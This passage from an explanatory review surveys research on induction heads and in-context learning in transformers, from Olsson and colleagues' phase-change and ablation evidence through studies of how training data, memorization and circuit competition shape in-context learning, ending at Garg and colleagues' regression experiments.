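The best-known argument is that induction heads appeared in the same window of training in which the token-loss difference rose. The difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. Olsson and colleagues also give a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. For the large models, the window was only about 1 or 2% of training. The loss curve also had a visible bump in this window. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

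They looked for other causes. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and small models trained only on books went through the same change. They also compared predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. The model became much better at predicting "leys", the last piece of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The new mistake is especially good evidence for induction heads, because a head that completes repeated patterns would produce it and a general improvement in language ability would not.

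The timing alone does not show that induction heads cause the whole rise in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the phase change might be when a model first learns to use one layer's output in another, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so two events could easily look simultaneous. The mechanism could also change later in training, even though the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens stays constant after the phase change. Models keep getting better at predicting the 50th token, so gaining another 0.4 nats by the 500th probably becomes harder and may require other mechanisms.

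### Changing the keys and removing heads

For stronger evidence, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha$, a number the head learns in training, into a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is 0, the key at "Lovelace" is the key of "Ada", and one layer can do what normally takes two. This is called a smeared key.

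If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models should go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one source among several, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than they did without smeared keys. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning, but noted that larger models might have other mechanisms.

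"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) presented ablation as its strongest evidence. The researchers ran each small model once and saved where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved attention held in place. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Holding the attention fixed isolates what a head contributes directly to the predictions. It therefore misses the contribution of previous-token heads, which matter because they change where induction heads attend.

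Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with feedforward networks. Removing a head can disrupt a feedforward network that depended on it only incidentally, and a feedforward network that uses two heads may work well enough with one. In one six-layer model, removing a particular induction head had the opposite effect on the score, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why. They did no ablations on their large models because the compute needed to remove each head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much.

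### Heads that match similar tokens

Exact repetition is a small part of what people mean by in-context learning, so Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads that do something more abstract. They described three in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In the table, the prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should attend to in random text. The copying score measures how much the head favours the tokens it attends to.

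| What the head does in ordinary text | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier phrases word for word | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Finds the next word to translate in an earlier sentence in another language | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Finds earlier lines that belong to the same category | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The category head was tested on made-up lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". A month with an animal has the label 0, a month with a fruit 1, a colour with an animal 2, and a colour with a fruit 3. At the colon in a new line, the head put about 65% of its attention on the labels of earlier lines in the same category. For "January bird", it mostly attended to "April fish" rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to another category.

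This comes close to a few-shot prompt. The head picks out the demonstrations that most resemble the query and copies their labels, which amounts to the nearest-neighbour method in statistics. However, these are three selected heads from one model. The translation head also has a low copying score, so it only weakly meets half of the definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues thought later layers might have to process its output before it becomes a translation. They presented the examples as showing that such heads could plausibly do more, but did not measure how much the model's performance depends on them.

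The mechanism makes this plausible. An induction head compares vectors, so if earlier layers give similar vectors to "April" and "January", the same comparison will match them. In the two-layer attention-only model, Olsson and colleagues could also work out from the weights that induction heads should help. The only other candidates were simple copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and learn little from context. They could not yet analyse the weights of induction heads in models with feedforward networks.

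### How far the evidence reaches

The remaining argument is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. Both go through the same phase change, form induction heads during it and gain about the same amount from context. If the mechanism were different in large models, one might expect some sign of it in these measurements. Olsson and colleagues themselves gave the main objection, which is that large models have many more heads, so other combinations of heads may also form during the phase change and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

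"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) graded its evidence separately for two claims: that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and that they account for most of it. For small attention-only models, it rated the evidence strong and causal for both claims. For small models with feedforward networks, it rated the evidence strong and causal for the first claim but only medium for the second. For large models, it rated the evidence medium for both. That evidence was correlational, with some mechanistic support for the first claim only.

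These grades apply to in-context learning defined as falling loss, and none of the six arguments rests on measurements of few-shot accuracy. Researchers later compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the demonstrated task, and disagreed about which kind matters more for few-shot accuracy. The hypothesis also concerns only transformers. LSTMs have no attention heads, yet they beat transformers in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Both Xie and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues suspected that LSTMs had an advantage because the data came from hidden Markov models.

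Two outside researchers repeated parts of the work, and Olsson and colleagues published their comments with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealized versions. For previous-token heads, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by removing the head. For induction heads, attending to exact matches, or to the first token, recovered about 65%. Also matching on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The simple rule is a good but incomplete description of what induction heads do, even in very small models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found heads that met the definition of induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two public model families.

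### Why induction heads appear abruptly

The phase change shows when induction heads form, but not why they form so suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two-layer attention-only transformers. Each sequence contained images of two handwritten characters with labels, then an image of a third character of the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the third character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could only get the answer from the context. Here in-context learning means getting the label right, which is closer to few-shot accuracy than to falling loss.

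The model first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which made it right about half the time. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Several second-layer heads became induction heads, although one would have been enough. The strongest head alone got about 98% of the answers right, and so did the other seven together. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so removing heads one at a time doesn't show what most of them do. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one second-layer head. All of these networks learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads seem to speed up training.

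To explain the abruptness, they used a toy model in which the output depends on a product. Reduced to single numbers, the model learns $a$, $b$ and $c$ so that $abc$ equals 1. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as high. Each part learns slowly until the others are in place, and then they all improve together. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, even though each part would learn smoothly on its own.

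Singh and colleagues looked for interacting parts in the real network by clamping, or fixing some activations at their ideal values throughout training. Clamping only the attention pattern of the previous-token head changed little. Clamping the complete output of the first layer shortened the phase change from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When they clamped everything needed for matching, the network learned to copy gradually, with no sudden drop in loss. From experiments like these they identified three interacting parts: recording the previous token, matching the query with the right key, and copying the attended label to the output. Earlier researchers had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

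More classes of characters made the matching part slower to learn, and more labels made the copying part slower to learn. Either one delayed the phase change. Singh and colleagues suggested that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, but they did not test this.

*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found that networks learn a task in a single phase when it only requires matching and copying, but go through several phases, with different circuits, when they have to meta-learn in context.

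### Formation time and the length of the context

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the course of training mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The model sees $N$ pairs, each made up of an item and a label, and then one of the items again, and it must give that item's label. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the training data have no preferred direction, the weights always keep a simple form that 19 numbers can describe, however large the model is. In their experiments only three of these numbers became large, and together they make an induction head:

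- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to the label whose recorded item matches.
- $\gamma$ passes the label that the second layer found to the output.

When they fixed the other 16 numbers at zero, the head formed in much the same way and even slightly faster.

They then proved how long each number takes to reach one half:

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

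$\Theta(N^2)$ means that the time grows in proportion to $N^2$ when $N$ is large, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long.

The model learns the output step first. Before training, the attention layers return an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up roughly $1/N$ of that average, so passing the average on lowers the loss a little. The model learns matching next. Every label already attends a little to its own item, but this signal is also only about $1/N$ as strong as it could be, and the two factors together make the rate of learning proportional to $1/N^2$. Once both steps are in place, the first layer quickly learns to attend to the preceding item. The previous-token head is therefore the last part to form, although it acts first when the model processes a text.

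The proof of these times assumes that only the three numbers can change, that all inputs are at right angles to each other, and that the query always repeats the last item. Measured times in the simplified model followed the predicted curve. The result is harder to apply to language models because ordinary text contains repetitions at many distances, and a model can learn from the close ones first. Lieberum had found that networks easily learn induction on artificial data with a context of only four tokens, and thought that learning induction depended more on the data than on the model.

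Full-size training runs also suggest that the heads that perform induction can change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads through the published training snapshots of three open language models of about a billion parameters. Induction appeared after about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia 1B and about 10 billion in OLMo 1B, somewhat later than in the models at Anthropic. In the third model, OLMoE, induction was already present in the first snapshot, at 20 billion tokens. The two strongest heads in that snapshot attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as much as they would have with evenly spread attention. By the end of training these figures had fallen to 3 and 1, and other heads were performing induction instead. An ablation of the finished model would therefore miss the heads that performed induction early in training.

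### Ablations in open language models

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) removed heads from three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The Anthropic team had not done this in any large model. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues measured how accurately the models predicted the next token in sequences of random vocabulary tokens, which they designed so that simple copying was not enough. A sequence might alternate at random between the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The next token after "c" is "a" in the second block and "b" in the third, so a model has to work out which block it is in. In the harder version, the blocks themselves formed larger repeating patterns.

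All three models learned to predict the sequences. When Saanum and colleagues set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect. This is causal evidence from models that have feedforward networks and are larger than any Olsson and colleagues had ablated. It covers only repeating sequences, where one would expect induction heads to matter most, and it does not show how much of the token-loss difference in ordinary text comes from them.

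The induction heads in earlier layers attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, while some in later layers learned to attend only to those from the right kind of block. Saanum and colleagues saw the same difference in an English text about visits to San Francisco and to San Antonio, where the writer saw the Alamo. The text ends with the writer realizing, after seeing the Alamo, how much they liked "San", so the next word should be "Antonio". At that final "San", a later head attended more to "Antonio", while an earlier one attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco".

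The later heads depend on others that record the context. Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual heads. For some heads, the classifiers predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a block was of the same type as the one before. One of these heads, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looked like an ordinary previous-token head. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it lost almost all of its preference for the right kind of block.

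## What training data produces in-context learning, 2022 to 2026

Lieberum suspected that induction depends more on the data than on the model. This is hard to check on web text, because researchers cannot change one property of the text, such as how often rare words repeat, and keep everything else the same. From 2022, researchers trained small networks on artificial sequences whose properties they controlled. Most of these studies tested whether a network could infer a mapping or rule from the prompt and follow it, which is closer to few-shot accuracy than to falling loss.

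### Clustered and rare items

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, started from how ordinary text differs from the balanced datasets of machine learning. Words come in bursts, so a rare name that appears once in an article will probably appear again soon. A few words are very common and most are rare. A word's meaning can also change with its context.

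Their networks read eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth image, the query. Every character class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels. In bursty sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could also find a matching character and copy its label. A second class also appeared three times, so the network could not identify the correct label by frequency alone.

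Chan and colleagues tested in-context and in-weights learning separately. The in-context test used two classes that had not appeared in training, with four examples each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in every prompt. The in-weights test used familiar classes with their usual labels but left the query's class out of the examples, so the network had to rely on memory. Guessing is right half the time on the first test and about once in 1,600 tries on the second.

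Networks trained on more bursty sequences did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. It was also stronger when each class had several possible labels, or when the images of a class were drawn by 20 different people instead of being identical. The effect of varied images surprised Chan and colleagues, because variation makes the task harder. It apparently hurt memorizing more than matching.

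None of these networks was good at both tests, but language models clearly memorize facts and learn from prompts. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one network by making some classes much more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the class of rank $x$ appears with probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With 12,800 classes and $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common classes account for about 29% of draws, while more than 11,000 classes each account for less than 0.01%. The network memorized the common classes and still learned new ones from the prompt. The distribution of word frequencies in natural languages also has an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warned that the best exponent could differ in other training setups.

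They took their results as evidence against the view, held by Xie and colleagues and by Min and colleagues, that models mostly draw on examples from training, since their networks could label characters absent from their training data. But the networks could do this by copying the label of a matching character, a rule that had worked in every bursty training sequence.

Gautam Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, reproduced these effects of the data in a small attention-only network. In-context learning appeared in the network when an induction head formed abruptly. Reddy traced the abruptness to a chain of operations the network had to learn in order, each useful only once the previous one worked.

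### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended training to as many as 50 million. Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Every training sequence was bursty, so the network could have solved the whole task by matching, yet it gradually stopped doing so.

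Deeper networks lost in-context learning about as fast as shallower ones. Training on more classes, or on data with a moderate Zipf skew, delayed the loss. When Singh and colleagues replaced the images with groups of token vectors from Meta's LLaMA language models, in-context learning also faded, and sooner than it had with images.

The most reliable remedy was L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights during training. With the right amount, in-context learning lasted until the end of the experiment, though the network then memorized almost nothing. Penalizing the feedforward networks or the image encoder helped, but penalizing only the attention layers did not. Other researchers had found that feedforward networks store much of what a transformer memorizes, so the result is consistent with the idea that memorized knowledge displaces in-context learning.

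### A hybrid strategy takes over

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for the mechanism in a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each sequence had two labelled characters and a query. By the end of training, the network had memorized which label belonged to the query's class, but it gave the right answer only if that label also appeared in the prompt. The label could be beside the wrong character. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

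Chan and colleagues' in-weights test cannot detect this strategy because it leaves the correct label out of the prompt. The network scored barely above chance on that test. Singh and colleagues added a test that swapped the labels of the two characters in the prompt. Early in training, most of the network's answers followed the prompt, but by the end nearly all followed the labels from training.

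Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which find a label in the prompt and copy it. They differ in the first layer, where each label position attends to the character before it under in-context learning, as in an induction circuit, and to itself under the hybrid strategy. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, the behaviour hardly changed.

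This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had settled on the hybrid strategy. That layer might have kept traces of an earlier in-context phase, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from networks trained only on data that the hybrid could solve. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped, but later ones did not.

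They summed this up in a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of its vectors, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big((1-abc)^2 + \mu\big)(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha\, a^2 d^2$$

Here $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer, $a$ for the first layer's in-context setting and $d$ for its hybrid setting. The last term penalizes having both settings at once. In-context learning ($a=b=c=1$, $d=0$) gives a loss of $\mu$, which they set to 0.1. The hybrid ($a=0$, $b=c=d=1$) gives a loss of zero. They made $d$ a longer vector than $a$, so $d$ learned more slowly. In the simulation, $a$ therefore rose first and later fell back to zero.

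If $\mu$ were zero, nothing would make the faster strategy disappear. Singh and colleagues guessed that in-context learning has a small disadvantage because it must match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while the hybrid strategy matches it to a fixed label. They therefore put the exact query image among the examples. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer either.

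### How many tasks a network must see

In these experiments a network can memorize whole tasks as well as individual labels. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear equations with eight coefficients. Each sequence contained up to 16 inputs $x$ with noisy outputs $y$ from one equation, whose coefficients $w$ came from a fixed list of $M$ possibilities.

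Two methods of prediction have exact formulas. The memorizing method assumes that the equation is on the list, and averages the listed coefficients according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The generalizing method is ridge regression, which fits new coefficients to the examples and keeps them from growing too large. It is the best possible method when the coefficients could be any values drawn from a bell curve.

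With up to about 64 training equations, the transformer predicted like the memorizing method and did badly on new equations. As the number of training equations $M$ grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Training longer on the same list made the transformer more like the memorizing method when $M$ was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when $M$ was above it, even though the memorizing method would have given a lower training loss.

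This conflicts with a simple form of the Bayesian account. Agarwal and colleagues noted that the predictor with the lowest training loss is the Bayesian one. In this case, that predictor is the memorizing method, whose prior contains only the equations on the list, but the network did not adopt it above the threshold. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior includes equations that the network never saw. "Non-Bayesian" in the title therefore means not Bayesian with respect to the prior from the training data.

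The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, from about $2^{14}$ equations for 8 coefficients to $2^{16}$ for 32, although the number needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, lowered the threshold. Enlarging a small network raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorize more. In runs below the threshold, the network often came close to ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it, much as in-context learning faded in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

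### Memorizing and generalizing in a tiny Markov example

A Markov chain is a sequence in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Suppose a network has trained on two chains with states A and B. The "switching" chain changes state 80% of the time, and the "sticky" chain stays in the same state 80% of the time. The network reads A B A B A and must give the probability that B comes next.

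The model can memorize, by identifying which of the two chains produced the sequence, or generalize, by estimating probabilities from the sequence alone. Either way, it can use one-point statistics, which are the frequencies of single states, or two-point statistics, which are the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. The generalizing strategies add one to every count so that no probability is zero.

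| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| One-point generalizing | B makes up 2 of the 5 states: (2+1)/(5+2) | 0.43 |
| One-point memorizing | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so they remain equally likely: (0.8+0.2)/2 | 0.50 |
| Two-point generalizing | B followed A both times: (2+1)/(2+2) | 0.75 |
| Two-point memorizing | Four switches make the switching chain 256 times as likely: 0.996 × 0.8 + 0.004 × 0.2 | 0.80 |

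Two-point memorizing is almost exactly right after five states. If the sequence instead comes from a new chain that switches 60% of the time, then after 100 A's, 60 of them followed by B, the two-point generalizing estimate is 61/102, or 0.60. By then the memorizing strategy assigns almost all its probability to the switching chain, so its estimate is 0.80. A longer sequence increases the probability it assigns to this wrong chain.

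### Four phases and four circuits

Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on a fixed set of $K$ chains and found that the models move between these four strategies depending on $K$ and the length of training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the phases and worked out how the network carries out each strategy. Their transformer had two layers, each with an attention head and a feedforward network, and they trained it on sequences of 256 states from chains with ten states and random transition probabilities.

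To trace the circuits, they used mean ablation on one connection at a time.

- **One-point generalizing.** The first attention head averages the whole sequence evenly, and the first feedforward network turns the average into a prediction. The current state plays almost no part.
- **One-point memorizing.** The head computes the same average. The two feedforward networks combine it with the current state to retrieve the probabilities of a memorized chain.
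- **Two-point generalizing.** The two heads form an induction circuit. The second head averages over every state that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and so estimates how often each comes next.
- **Two-point memorizing.** The first head records the previous state at each position, as in an induction circuit. The first feedforward network turns each neighbouring pair into a code, the second head averages these codes, and the second feedforward network combines the average with the current state to make a prediction.

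Gibson and colleagues call the circuit for two-point memorizing a task recognition head. In symbols,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

where $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, $\lambda$ is the code for a pair, $\varphi_n$ is the average, which they call a task vector, and $\psi$ makes the prediction $\hat{\pi}_n$. The code has to be nonlinear. If the code for "AB" were just a code for A plus a code for B, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, and ABABAB would look almost the same as AAABBB.

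When the researchers moved a task vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted using the first chain's probabilities. This is causal evidence that the vector identifies the chain. The traced circuit is incomplete in networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, where its connections alone reproduced the memorizing behaviour poorly, although swapping the vectors still worked.

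### Two thresholds in the number of chains

Every network began with one-point generalizing. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then moved to one-point memorizing and gradually to two-point memorizing. With more, it switched abruptly to two-point generalizing. A network trained on between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains would eventually switch from that strategy to memorizing. Gibson and colleagues expect a network trained on more chains than that to generalize indefinitely.

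The lower threshold comes from competition between the induction head and memorization. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit first predicts better receives more of the training signal, which increases its advantage. In 64 runs with 94 chains, the induction head either formed early or did not form within 50,000 training steps. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by giving the second feedforward network the identity of the current chain raised it about tenfold.

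To explain the abrupt jump, they reduced the transformer to a model with eight parameters plus the positional preferences of its heads. Two numbers control the induction head. The strength with which the first head attends to the previous state is $\delta$, and the strength of the second head's matching is $\beta$. Both start at zero, where the loss is nearly flat, and at first they grow at the rates

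$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

Here $N$ is the length of the sequence, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, and $I$ measures how much the next state depends on the current one. $F_1$ comes from a slight tendency of random chains to return to a state after two steps. With ten states, the average chance of returning is about 10.8% instead of 10%. This correlation leads the first head to attend to the previous state before that information is useful for induction. Once $\beta$ and $\delta$ are large enough, the softmax makes the loss drop steeply.

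Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state at random. As the theory predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of the training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts that the jump takes a time proportional to $N/\log N$ when the network predicts only the last state, and a small transformer trained with a simple optimizer matched this. Transformers with more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings fit the theory less well. Muşat and colleagues had found a much steeper dependence on length, $N^2$, but in their data the item to be matched occurred only once in the context. In a chain with ten states, longer sequences contain many more matches.

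The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because training can't continue forever. The time from when a network began two-point generalizing to when memorizing replaced it grew roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of training chains. This puts the threshold near 7,000, and a network trained on 5,250 chains would generalize for four times as long as one trained on 3,500. A different extrapolation, from the share of chains that a network had memorized, gave about 5,000. The number of chains the network can retrieve seems to set the limit. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the final feedforward network cut the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the network that encodes the pairs made almost no difference.

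### Fit, complexity and speed

Before Gibson and colleagues' work, researchers disagreed about why networks stop memorizing as the number of tasks grows. Some thought the networks run out of capacity. Nguyen and Reddy, in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), attributed the change to how fast each circuit learns. Both explanations fit the two thresholds that Gibson and colleagues described, because learning speed sets the lower one and capacity sets the upper one.

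Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), gave a more general account. They treat a network as a mixture of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, and training as a process that shifts weight between them. The weight of each strategy depends on how well it fits the data and how complex it is. Simplified, the comparison is

$$\text{preference for memorizing} \approx n\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

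where $n$ is the amount of training data, $\Delta L$ is how much loss memorizing saves per token, and $\Delta C$ is its extra complexity. Suppose memorizing saves 0.01 nats per token and costs 20,000 nats in complexity. Generalizing is preferable for the first two million tokens and memorizing after that. Twice as many tasks would roughly double the cost and double the waiting time. This accounts for generalization that appears early and then fades, and for why it fades later when the training data contain more tasks.

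The race that Gibson and colleagues describe is hard to explain as a trade-off between fit and complexity. When they slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold doubled, even though the loss that each fully learned strategy could reach and its complexity as a solution stayed the same. The trade-off can explain this only if "complexity" also includes how hard a strategy is to learn by gradient descent.

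### Whether in-context learning needs attention

Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on their image sequences. These networks had the same depth and number of parameters as the transformer, but none did better than chance on the in-context test under any of the many training settings the researchers tried. Transformers also failed when the data lacked burstiness or enough classes, so the researchers concluded that in-context learning depends on both the architecture and the data.

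The result does not hold for every task, because LSTMs beat transformers in Xie and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason comes from Gibson and colleagues' simplified model, which has no attention. It receives neighbouring pairs directly and averages their codes. The model memorized the chains when there were few of them, but with many chains and a task vector of at least about 100 entries, enough to hold all ten-by-ten transition probabilities, it predicted almost as well as two-point generalizing, without an induction head. Recurrent networks can also keep running averages, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that even networks of chemical reactions could do this computation.

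Averaging requires larger vectors as the number of possible items grows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, far more than the 12,288 entries in each of GPT-3's vectors. An induction head avoids this problem by looking up only the pairs that begin with the current token. Chan and colleagues' task also requires looking up one particular character among many, which may be why their recurrent networks failed.

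### From small networks to language models

Researchers can change one property of a small network's training data and observe the effect, which they can't do with a finished language model. Such experiments are good evidence that a property can produce in-context learning, or that an architecture can carry out a strategy, but their exact numbers are much less likely to transfer to large language models. Raventós and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them, so a threshold of 16,000 equations or 94 chains has no direct equivalent for GPT-3.

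It is also unclear whether language models lose in-context learning if they are trained for long enough. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that nobody had seen this happen because language has many rare words and a Zipf distribution, both of which delay it. They warned that small models trained on more and more text might lose the ability without their developers noticing, since the training loss would still be falling. All their evidence came from sequences of items and labels.

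Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tracked how in-context learning developed during training in open Pythia language models of different sizes. The models could continue patterns of random tokens, which they could hardly have memorized. But they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, whereas a program that only copied would treat all tokens alike. Experiments that train models on a few interchangeable symbols cannot detect this effect.

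In-context learning also developed differently in the Pythia models than in small networks. It grew gradually on harder tasks, such as translating words from a few examples. On easier pattern-copying tasks it seemed to appear abruptly, but Niu and colleagues thought the published snapshots might be too far apart to show a gradual rise.

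## Transformers that learn regression in their prompt, from 2022

Brown and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3's training text contained puzzles like theirs. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training transformers from scratch on numbers instead of language. Each prompt contains pairs of an input $x$ and an output $f(x)$, all from one hidden function, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict. The function changes from prompt to prompt.

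By their definition, a model $M$ learns a class of functions in context, up to an error $\epsilon$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(M(P) - f(x_{\text{query}}))^2\big] \le \epsilon, \qquad P = (x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}})$$

The average runs over random functions from the class and random inputs. Garg and colleagues said they used "in-context learning" in the sense of Brown and colleagues' paper, learning a task from examples, and noted that Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly. Their version is narrower than few-shot prompting because the prompts have no instructions or label words with familiar meanings, and the researchers train the model on the same kind of prompt they test it on. The results therefore can't explain why a model trained on ordinary text learns from its prompt. But the best possible prediction is known, so researchers can compare the network's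 predictions with those of specific algorithms.

### Learning random functions

Garg and colleagues mostly studied linear functions, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where the input $x$ and the weights $w$ are lists of 20 numbers drawn from a bell curve. Their model used the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it for 500,000 steps on 64 new prompts per step, each with its own function, for a total of about 32 million functions.

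They compared it with least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error on the examples. With 20 noiseless examples, least squares recovers all 20 weights exactly. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Two simpler methods did much worse. One averaged the outputs of the nearest inputs, and the other estimated the weights by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the examples.

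The model could not have reached this accuracy by memorizing functions from training, because even the closest of 32 million random weight vectors would give an error of about 0.2. It also did almost as well when Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 different functions.

They then trained separate transformers on three harder classes of functions, again with 20 inputs.

| Function class | Examples | Transformer's error | Comparison |
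|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 nonzero weights | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 for Lasso, a form of least squares that favours weights of zero |
| Two-layer neural network | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 for a network of the same design trained on the examples |
| Decision tree of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program for learning trees |

The comparison for decision trees favours the transformer because it was trained on millions of trees from the same distribution, while XGBoost had only the 100 examples. These trees depend only on the sign of each input, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received the signs instead of the numbers.

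The linear model did not behave exactly like least squares when the prompts changed. Multiplying the inputs by 3 raised its error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58, while multiplying the weights by 3 raised it only to 0.028. Least squares would have made no error in either case.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

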